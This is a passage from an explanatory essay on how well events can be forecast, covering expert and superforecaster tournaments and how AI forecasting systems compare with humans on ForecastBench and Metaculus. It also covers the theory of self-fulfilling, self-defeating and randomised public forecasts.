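The Brier scores get worse with time partly because more countries change over a longer period, which makes the outcomes more uncertain. Comparing them with the scores in the third column adjusts for this. The nuclear experts' squared error was about two-thirds lower than the third column's at 10 years and half lower at 25 years. For borders, the reduction shrank from about a third to an eighth. The third column is a demanding benchmark, because nobody in 1997 could have known how many countries would change by 2022.

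Experts were better than non-experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. When nuclear experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting new nuclear powers more often. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb may be better understood than the causes of border changes.

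Some of the long-range error may have come from poor arithmetic. If the risk of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% risk every five years therefore implies a 41% risk over 25 years. Most forecasters who gave a substantial five-year risk raised it too little for the longer periods, although the nuclear experts came closest to the formula. A forecaster who expected the risk to fall over time would have been right to give a lower figure than the formula does.

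Averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. A more complex method did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. The complex method assumes that forecasters have different information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters disagreed over the shorter periods because they knew different things, whereas most of the disagreement at 25 years was noise.

The evidence for long-range skill is thin. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. To test whether experts beat non-experts, the researchers counted 126 combinations of country and time span as separate cases, but many involve the same country, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also acknowledge that critics could attribute the success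 to easy questions in a peaceful period.

History also ran only once, unlike the music experiment. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the others, and they scored better because there was no war. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 across their 10- and 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from the absence of nuclear war whether the experts had judged the risk better or were lucky.

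### Superforecasters and social scientists

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives their scores on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first whose answers became known.

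Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or trends that continued.

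Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak. It didn't beat extrapolating the trend. A median can cancel individual errors but not those that most people share, and many of these forecasters had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI systems only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave them 8.6%, but the systems did win one by then. Both groups overestimated green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

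The tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. Short-term accuracy didn't help, because forecasters who had done well on the first questions were as worried about catastrophes by 2100 as those who had done badly.

In the Forecasting Collaborative, social scientists' forecasts of social trends were also no more accurate, on average, than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average. Teams of researchers received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, then forecast each month of the following year (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*). Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, relied on past data and used simpler models.

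### The choice of questions

These scores all depend on which questions the organisers chose. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that *Expert Political Judgment* left out questions that experts would have found too easy. One of Tetlock's rules was not to bother the experts too often with "dumb questions". Caplan concludes that the results show how experts do on controversial questions, not how much they know overall.

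A reader of Econlib compared this with betting on American football. Gamblers usually bet on whether a strong team will beat a weak one by more than a certain number of points, rather than on whether it will win. Bookmakers choose that number to make the bet hard to call, so even someone who knows a lot about football may do little better than chance.

The choice of questions can have a very large effect on measured accuracy. Suppose a tournament asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions about politics. The answers to 900 are nearly settled, with a true chance of "yes" of 1% for half of them and 99% for the rest. For the other 100, the chance is 30% for half and 70% for the rest. A forecaster who knows all these probabilities would have an R² of 0.88 on the full set, but 0.16 if the tournament asked only the 100 uncertain questions. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that politics is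 mostly unpredictable.

A tournament score applies only to the questions asked, so it does not set an upper limit on how well politics as a whole can be predicted. Nobody knows what the full set of political questions would be. It could include millions of trivial ones, such as whether France will still exist next week, and an organiser could make politics look almost perfectly predictable by adding enough of them. Tetlock and colleagues propose that optimists and sceptics about forecasting take turns choosing questions that are hard for the other side. This would make the contest fairer, although the score would still apply only to the questions they chose.

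Question selection is less of a problem when comparing forecasters who answered the same questions. Easier questions would have widened the experts' lead over random guessing, but as Collins points out, comparing experts with simple extrapolation is more useful. Extrapolation, which assumes things will go on as before, would also have done very well on questions whose answers were nearly settled.

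## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI systems that can read far more than they do should be at most slightly more accurate. This can now be tested, because AI systems answer many of the same kinds of questions as people in forecasting tournaments.

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best humans on questions about the next few months. Nobody yet knows how much more they can improve.

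### How an AI system makes a forecast

Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, runs major language models as simple AI forecasters in a benchmark called FutureEval. Each model receives the question, the rules for deciding the answer, a summary of recent news and a set of instructions. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 tournament, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability.

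The best systems wrap one or more models in a larger program, known as a scaffold or harness, that adds several steps:

1. **Search.** The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards pages that are old or irrelevant.
2. **Repeated estimates.** Several models, or several runs of one model, each make a forecast.
3. **Aggregation.** The system takes the median, or has another model read all the reasoning and settle on one number.
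4. **Adjustment.** The developer corrects the probabilities using the system's past errors. One method, Platt scaling, shifts the log of the odds and multiplies it by a constant. With no shift and a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In the spring tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots did better against human professionals than the best bot alone, but a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse than the small teams.

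Scaffolding gives specialised forecasting systems only a small lead over general models like ChatGPT and Claude. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that lead at about six months.

### Tests on past events

Developers often test AI forecasters on past events because they can score the forecasts immediately. They can also change the instructions and rerun the same questions, which is impossible with people, who remember the answers.

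Tests of AI forecasters, like tests on old social media posts, can leak the answers to the model. A model's training text may run later than its developer believes, and a search engine may give an old date to a page that has since been updated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier studies, describes both problems as plausible in one study that claimed an AI system had beaten a human crowd. That system also won only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities using Platt scaling, which they had not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

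Even a small amount of leaked information can account for a narrow lead over human forecasters. The review describes another system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If a system reads ten results per question, and leaks are independent, about 15% of questions would have at least one leaked page. Most of these pages might not reveal the answer, but leaks that revealed it for just 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole gap.

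The same caution applies to *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, which reports an adjusted score of 71.0 on 400 past questions, compared with 70.9 for superforecasters. Stronger evidence comes from tests where forecasters submit their predictions before anyone knows the answers.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

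The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess.

Superforecasters were clearly ahead of language models at first. Longterm Wiki's *ForecastBench* gives adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. It reports a projection that language models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

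The best AI forecasters seem to have caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a real difference can go undetected when there is too little data.

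AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of judgement, because many concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8. By 11 August, Cassi's system was ahead of them by 76.6 to 75.6.

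The superforecasters' score fell by almost five points in those four months even though they had made no new forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) attributes the fall to the index, which depends on the average inaccuracy of market prices across all questions. That average had risen by 37%.

Dominus also calculated how much each forecaster improved on the market price, which is easier to interpret. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). The 0.005 difference between them is far smaller than either margin of error.

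This comparison relies on limited human data from 39 superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have answers so far. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of them the same as the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

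Forecasters also receive the market price as part of each market question. ForecastBench's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Superforecasters saw the price too, and when everyone starts from the same good estimate, their scores will be close whether or not they are near the limit of what can be predicted.

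### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus tests AI systems and people on the same questions, using up-to-date human forecasts. It compares the median forecast of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen for their skill, with the combined forecast of the ten best bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts.

The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots said 70% and the Pros said 80%, and the event happened, the bots would score about −13. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the average scores for each season.

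| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress in the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the Pros. In February 2026, Metaculus had projected that AI would not pass the Pros until mid-2027.

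The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95% interval of −4.9 to 2.4. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points. The bots could therefore be somewhat better than the Pros or still somewhat worse, and the change between the two seasons could easily be noise.

Individual Pros kept a clearer lead over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Since the Pro team and the bot team scored almost the same, combining forecasts seems to help bots more than it helps Pros, perhaps because a single bot makes more erratic errors.

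### The AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that anyone can enter, so people and AI systems compete directly. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

An AI system won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place, while humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

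Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, won with a system on which he estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million, so his system's advantage did not come from an expensive secret method.

The win is weaker evidence than the headline suggests because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and with so many entrants and few questions, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five than for one finishing first, though this also depends on how many entered.

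### How much error remains

The best forecasters are much harder to beat than typical ones. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The combined forecast of many superforecasters is even harder to beat, and AI systems now roughly match it.

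Perfect forecasts would have a Brier score of zero. The table shows how far away that is, using the scores Dominus reports for the superforecasters' 57 market questions. The fourth row is hypothetical and assumes an AI system that beats the superforecasters by 0.005 on the same questions, which is Cassi's lead over them when both are measured against the market.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Error left, compared with always saying 50% |
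|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| Market price | 0.100 | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.083 | 33% |
| AI system slightly better than superforecasters | 0.078 | 31% |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0% |

An AI system could therefore outperform the best humans even if its squared error was still 94% of theirs. As in any tournament, these percentages depend on the choice of questions. For example, half of ForecastBench's market questions were nearly settled, with a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

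Crowds of forecasters are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with some bias in highly consequential areas. Good calibration doesn't show that the remaining error is chance, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters can have much to learn, as in the job-loss example.

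Suppose a superforecaster assigns a probability of either 9% or 91% on every question and is perfectly calibrated. The less likely outcome then happens 9% of the time, and the Brier score is 0.082, almost the same as the real superforecasters' score. Three situations could produce this record.

| The true chance of the less likely outcome | Superforecaster's Brier score | Best possible Brier score |
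|---|---|---|
| 9% on every question | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1% on half the questions and 17% on the other half | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| 0% or 100%, because facts that someone could find already settle the answer | 0.082 | 0 |

No AI system could improve on the superforecaster in the first situation, while in the last, all the error comes from missing information. The superforecaster's record isn't enough to tell which situation holds, and neither is an identical score from an AI system that reads the same news.

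The Metaculus results provide some evidence that both humans and bots could forecast more accurately. The margin of error in spring implies that the teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, roughly the gap between forecasts of 70% and 84%. If two forecasters have equal Brier scores but make different forecasts, the average of their forecasts must score better than either, by a quarter of the average squared difference. For a constant difference of 14 percentage points, the gain is 0.005. If the teams really are equally accurate, each could therefore improve by averaging its forecasts with the other's, although the gain would be small compared with the remaining error.

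People and AI systems can also make the same error, which comparing them would not reveal. Alexander notes that both have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Some experts he spoke to thought these underestimates might be one large correlated mistake. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from how often something has happened before works badly in this field. If they are right, better reasoning from the same public facts could remove some of the error.

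### Whether accuracy is levelling off

AI systems scored about the same as the Pros for two seasons, which could mean that their progress is levelling off or that they are still improving. Scores can naturally cluster near human level for a while, even if the limit is far higher, because AI systems and people rely on much the same news and market prices.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that fits this explanation. An AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions did no better than the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters did beat the market. A system that closely follows market prices will stop improving once it is about as accurate as they are, whatever the true limit on accuracy is.

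People who work on AI forecasting mostly expect further gains. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, that AI forecasters still have a lot of room to improve because some of their flaws look easy to fix. For example, they can't always open web pages that people can read. He expects overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability to be harder to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that its benchmark is not saturated and that AI systems may surpass superforecasters.

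Nobody has shown that the gains extend to forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge there, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

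One of the institute's projects could directly measure a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, at least in a game. Alexander reports that its researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can replay a game many times from the same saved position and measure how much of a forecaster's error is due to chance, as with the parallel music markets. Real elections and wars can't be replayed, so the best available evidence will be whether AI systems keep improving on new questions, and whether the improvement stops even when developers give them better information.

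## Predictions that change what they predict

The forecasters in these tournaments had almost no influence on the events they were forecasting. But when a central bank forecasts a recession, or a newspaper reports that a candidate is almost certain to win, people may act on the forecast and change the result. Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

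If publishing a forecast always made it wrong, accurate public forecasts of human affairs would be impossible in principle, however much forecasters knew. At least one prominent economist believed that economic forecasting had this problem, but later mathematical work showed that he was only partly right.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), illustrates the idea with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's Comet has no effect on its orbit.

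Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. In his example, a bank is sound until people believe a prediction that it will fail. Anyone who made that prediction could later cite the failure as proof of having been right. A good record of predictions that influence their own outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything.

Self-fulfilling beliefs can also distort the data forecasters learn from. Merton describes white trade unionists who excluded Black workers from their unions because they saw Black workers as strikebreakers. After the First World War, many of the excluded workers were unemployed, and employers facing strikes were among the few who would hire them. Merton notes that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions later admitted Black members. A statistical model fitted to the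 earlier data might have predicted strikebreaking well, but it would have failed once the unions changed their rules.

A self-defeating prediction makes itself false. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts are inevitably self-defeating. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to outguess the other. He also thought the economy was too complex to have the regular patterns that forecasters at Harvard claimed to have found, but this is a separate objection because it applies whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

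In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises gives the example of a boom that is forecast to last until December. If people hear the forecast in May, they will try to sell before December, and their selling will end the boom early. If the boom always lasted half as long as the latest forecast, a forecast of six months would produce a boom of three months, and a forecast of three months would produce one of six weeks. The only forecast that would come true is that the boom is ending now, and publishing it would cause a crash.

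Whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a route are hermits. A warning about heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another, which may leave the first road clear.

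### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1954, two papers disputed the claim that accurate public forecasts were impossible. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market price of a commodity. Both papers argued that a forecaster could include the public's reaction in the forecast.

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters prefer to support whoever is behind, so once there is a published forecast, the result follows this rule:

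vote share = 0.7 − 0.4 × published forecast

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 55%, which would have been correct if kept private, the candidate gets only 0.7 − 0.22 = 48% and loses. A published forecast of 50% comes true, because the candidate then gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 50%. No other published forecast would come true, because 50% is the only solution to x = 0.7 − 0.4x.

At least one forecast the pollster could publish will be correct if the result responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. The candidate's share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result goes from at or above the forecast to at or below it, and without a jump the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument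 to several quantities at once, and so did Grunberg and Modigliani.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making an accurate private forecast, and that publishing it adds little difficulty. However, their theorem establishes only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster also needs to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If only half the voters in the example listen to the pollster, the rule becomes 0.625 − 0.2 × forecast, and the correct forecast is about 52%. A pollster who assumed that everyone was listening would publish 50%, and the candidate would get 52.5%.

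Trial and error can find the correct forecast if people react only weakly to what is published. A pollster who published 55% and then kept publishing the share implied by the latest figure would publish 48%, then 50.8%, then 49.7%, and would soon be very close to 50%. If people react more strongly, so that the share is, for example, 1.25 − 1.5 × forecast, the correct figure is still 50%, but the same procedure moves away from it. Starting at 52%, it gives 47%, then 54.5%, then about 43%.

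More than one forecast can also be correct. In Merton's story, a trusted expert who announced that the bank would survive would be right, and so would one who announced that it would fail. Palacio-Vera concludes that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a correct private one isn't. Before the announcement, there may be no way to tell what depositors will do. The announcement then determines what they do, so the forecaster has caused the result more than foreseen it.

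The theorem's conditions can also fail in more realistic models of an economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

### Jumps that leave no correct forecast

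Many institutions act when a forecast crosses a threshold, which makes outcomes change abruptly at that threshold. For example, school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls on one side of a cutoff.

Suppose each student in a school has a 60% chance of dropping out without help and a 20% chance with it. The school helps every student whose forecast risk is above 50%. No forecast can then be correct, because a student with a forecast above 50% gets help and has a true risk of 20%, while a student with a forecast of 50% or less gets no help and has a true risk of 60%.

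The forecaster in this example knows the students' risks and the school's rule perfectly. The only difficulty is that the forecaster must give the school one number that will still be right after the school has used it. The forecaster could avoid this problem by giving the school two numbers, the risk with help and the risk without it.

### Randomised forecasts

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a randomised forecast can be calibrated however outcomes respond to it, even if a small change in the forecast makes them jump, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

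In the school example, the forecaster could choose 750 of every 1,000 students at random and give each a forecast of exactly 50%. The other 250 would get 50.1%. The 750 would receive no help, and 450 of them would drop out. The 250 would receive help, and 50 of them would drop out. In total, 500 of the 1,000 would drop out, which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

These forecasts are calibrated only for someone who treats 50% and 50.1% as practically the same. Anyone who checked the two groups separately would find dropout rates of 60% and 20%. The guarantee in Perdomo's own example has the same restriction, because it covers only checks whose results change smoothly with the forecast. Someone who knew the school's rule could privately forecast 60% for one group and 20% for the other, with an R² of 0.12, compared with about zero for the published forecasts.

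The earlier papers had shown only that a correct forecast exists, but Perdomo also explains how to find one. The forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand how people will react:

1. The forecaster makes a forecast for one person, sees what happens, and repeats this for many people.
2. Before each new forecast, the forecaster adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to similar people and similar forecasts. If forecasts near some value have been too low, the next one should be higher. The forecaster looks for the value at which the past errors cancel out.
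3. After many rounds, the forecaster has a long list of the forecasting rules used so far. For each new person, the forecaster picks one of these rules at random and applies it.

The average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. This is about as fast as a forecaster could learn if nobody reacted to the predictions. The method can also produce calibrated predictions within many groups of people at once.

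Perdomo then shows that such forecasts may be useless. In his example, the event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is above 50%.

| Published forecast | Chance of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.21 |
| 50% or just above, at random | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

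Only the randomised forecast in the third row is calibrated, but it explains none of the variance in outcomes and has the worst Brier score in the table. Forecasting 0% or 100% would be far more accurate.

However, the forecasts of 0% and 100% score well only because they make the event almost impossible or almost certain. They don't distinguish the cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't, so their R² is no better than zero either. Comparing Brier scores therefore has a drawback when the forecast changes how uncertain the outcome is, because a forecast can score better without being more informative about the event.

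Calibration can also conflict with the purpose of a forecast. If the forecaster in the school example gave every student a 51% chance of dropping out, all 1,000 would get help and only 200 would drop out. The forecasts would be badly wrong, but 300 fewer students would drop out than with the calibrated forecasts.

Perdomo's theorem shows that public forecasts can be calibrated even when people react to them, but not that the forecasts will be accurate about individual cases. It assumes that the forecaster can practise on many people who all respond in the same stable way, and that each forecast affects only the person it is about. But a presidential election happens once, and everyone sees the same forecast. A forecaster could still pick a number at random, but would have no similar elections from which to learn the right odds.

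### Reactions in economies, markets and elections

Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. A model fitted to past data may depend on what people expected the government to do, so it can fail when the government changes its policy. Suppose that firms have hired more workers whenever inflation was unexpectedly high. In the data, high inflation will go with low unemployment. But if the government relies on this pattern and announces that it will keep inflation high, workers and firms will expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra hiring may never happen. More data from before the announcement would not help, just as Young's forecaster could not learn about region B from more cases in region A.

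Financial markets give people a strong reason to react to forecasts, because anyone who believes a share will rise can profit by buying it. Suppose one type of share earns five percentage points a year more than others as long as nobody has noticed. Once investors expect an extra return, they bid up the price, and each point they expect reduces the return they earn by four points. The only forecast that comes true is one point, since 5 − 4 × 1 = 1. If each expected point reduced the return by nine points, the correct forecast would be half a point. The more strongly investors react, the closer the correct public forecast is to no extra return.

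Real markets seem to behave somewhat like this. In 2016, the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported that patterns in stock returns weakened after academics published them. Some weakening would have happened anyway, because a pattern found in old data may be partly a coincidence. But McLean and Pontiff also examined the years between the end of each study's data and its publication, when investors were less likely to know about the pattern. The patterns weakened in those years too, and weakened further after publication. This suggests that investors did respond to the research, though not enough to eliminate the patterns.

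The size of the reaction is less clear in elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two opposite effects of polls. In the bandwagon effect, voters move towards the leading party, and in the underdog effect, they move towards a trailing one. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. If the two are about equally strong, they will mostly cancel out, and publishing a poll will hardly change the result.

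Forecasts may also affect whether people vote. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2020 that election forecasts stated as a candidate's probability of winning made people more certain of the result and less inclined to vote. A candidate with an 85% chance of winning may be expecting only 52% of the vote, but people can easily mistake the 85% for a vote share and think the race is already over.

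An effect on turnout changes the winner only if it is large and falls mainly on one side. If 2% of the leading candidate's voters in a 52–48 race stayed at home and all of the rival's voted, the leader's share would fall by only half a point. The leader would lose only if almost 8% of their supporters stayed at home. Behavior in an experiment is also an imperfect guide to turnout in a real election, where people have many other reasons to vote.

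### Keeping a forecast secret

A forecaster can avoid the public's reaction by not publishing the forecast. The pollster in the earlier example could write down 55%, tell nobody, and be right. But a forecast is usually valuable because it helps someone decide what to do, and acting on it can also change the outcome. Even if the students in the school example never saw their forecasts, the forecasts would still be self-defeating, because the counsellors use them to decide whom to help.

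Acting on a forecast can also reveal it. Suppose an investment fund secretly expects a share that now costs $100 to be worth $110 when the company reports its profits next month. Each million shares the fund buys raises the price by $1. The first shares cost about $100 each, so the fund makes nearly $10 on each, but the profit on each additional share gets smaller. The fund earns the most, $50 million, by buying 10 million shares, which raises the price to $110. The fund was right about the share's value, but the rise it expected next month has already happened, and anyone watching the price can tell that someone expected good news.

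A smaller investor with the same forecast could buy a few hundred shares without noticeably moving the price. A family that privately expects a coup can leave the country without changing the chance of a coup. Secrecy works best for people whose actions are too small to affect the event. But if a government secretly expects a bank run and lends the bank money, the loan may prevent the run, or may start it if depositors find out.

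### An agent who does the opposite

Philosophers have studied an extreme case in which someone learns a prediction about their own behaviour and deliberately proves it wrong. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a predictor that must print the number, 0 or 1, that an agent will choose. The agent reads the printout and then chooses the other number, so the prediction is always wrong.

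Rummens and Cuypers argue that no amount of knowledge or computing power would allow the predictor to print the right number, even if the past completely determines the future. The agent doesn't need free will, because a simple program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would also make the prediction wrong. Calculating faster doesn't help, because the predictor has to print its answer early enough for the agent to read it.

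This is like the school example, where the result jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold. Letting the predictor give a probability would help only in the weak sense of Perdomo's theorem. If the agent chooses 1 whenever the stated chance of a 1 is 50% or less, and 0 otherwise, the predictor could pick randomly between 50% and a number just above it. The agent would choose 1 half the time, so the forecasts would be calibrated, but nobody could use them to tell what the agent was going to do.

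The predictor may still be able to compute exactly what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it prints 0 whenever it can't find a number that would come true. It can then compute that it will print 0 and that the agent will respond with 1. It can't print 1, because the agent would then choose 0. If it could write a second answer and seal it in an envelope, it could write 1 and be right.

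In the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the paradox, the agent can defy a prediction even if it stays sealed in an envelope. The agent has the same information and abilities as the predictor, and so can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must be false or insufficient to determine the choice, and that human behaviour is therefore essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers reject this conclusion because, in a deterministic universe, complete information does imply what the agent will do, and an observer outside the universe could work it out. A predictor inside the universe can fail because making the prediction is a physical event that may affect what the agent does. Scriven's argument also applies only to agents who can reproduce the predictor's reasoning, since an agent who can't, and who doesn't learn the prediction another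 way, can't deliberately defy it.

Philosophers disagree about what the paradox implies for the all-knowing intellect that Laplace imagined. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) considers what would happen if that intellect had to reveal its prediction to a device built to defy it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Rummens and Cuypers take a middle position, accepting that an outside observer could predict everything but denying that a predictor inside the universe always could.

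Even when made from inside the universe, most predictions don't have this problem. Rummens and Cuypers note that physically calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on the planet, but one far too small to matter. People can be much more sensitive to predictions than planets are, but they don't usually try to defy them. Someone who hears a prediction that they will help a neighbour repair a shed tomorrow may see no reason to change their plans, and the prediction will come true.

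## Arguments that some events are unpredictable in principle

An agent who wants to defy a prediction must first learn it or work it out. Three other arguments for limits on prediction would hold even if every forecast stayed secret. They concern chaos, future discoveries, and opponents who try to outguess each other.

### Small errors that grow

The argument from chaos goes as follows:

1. Nobody can measure the present state of anything with perfect precision.
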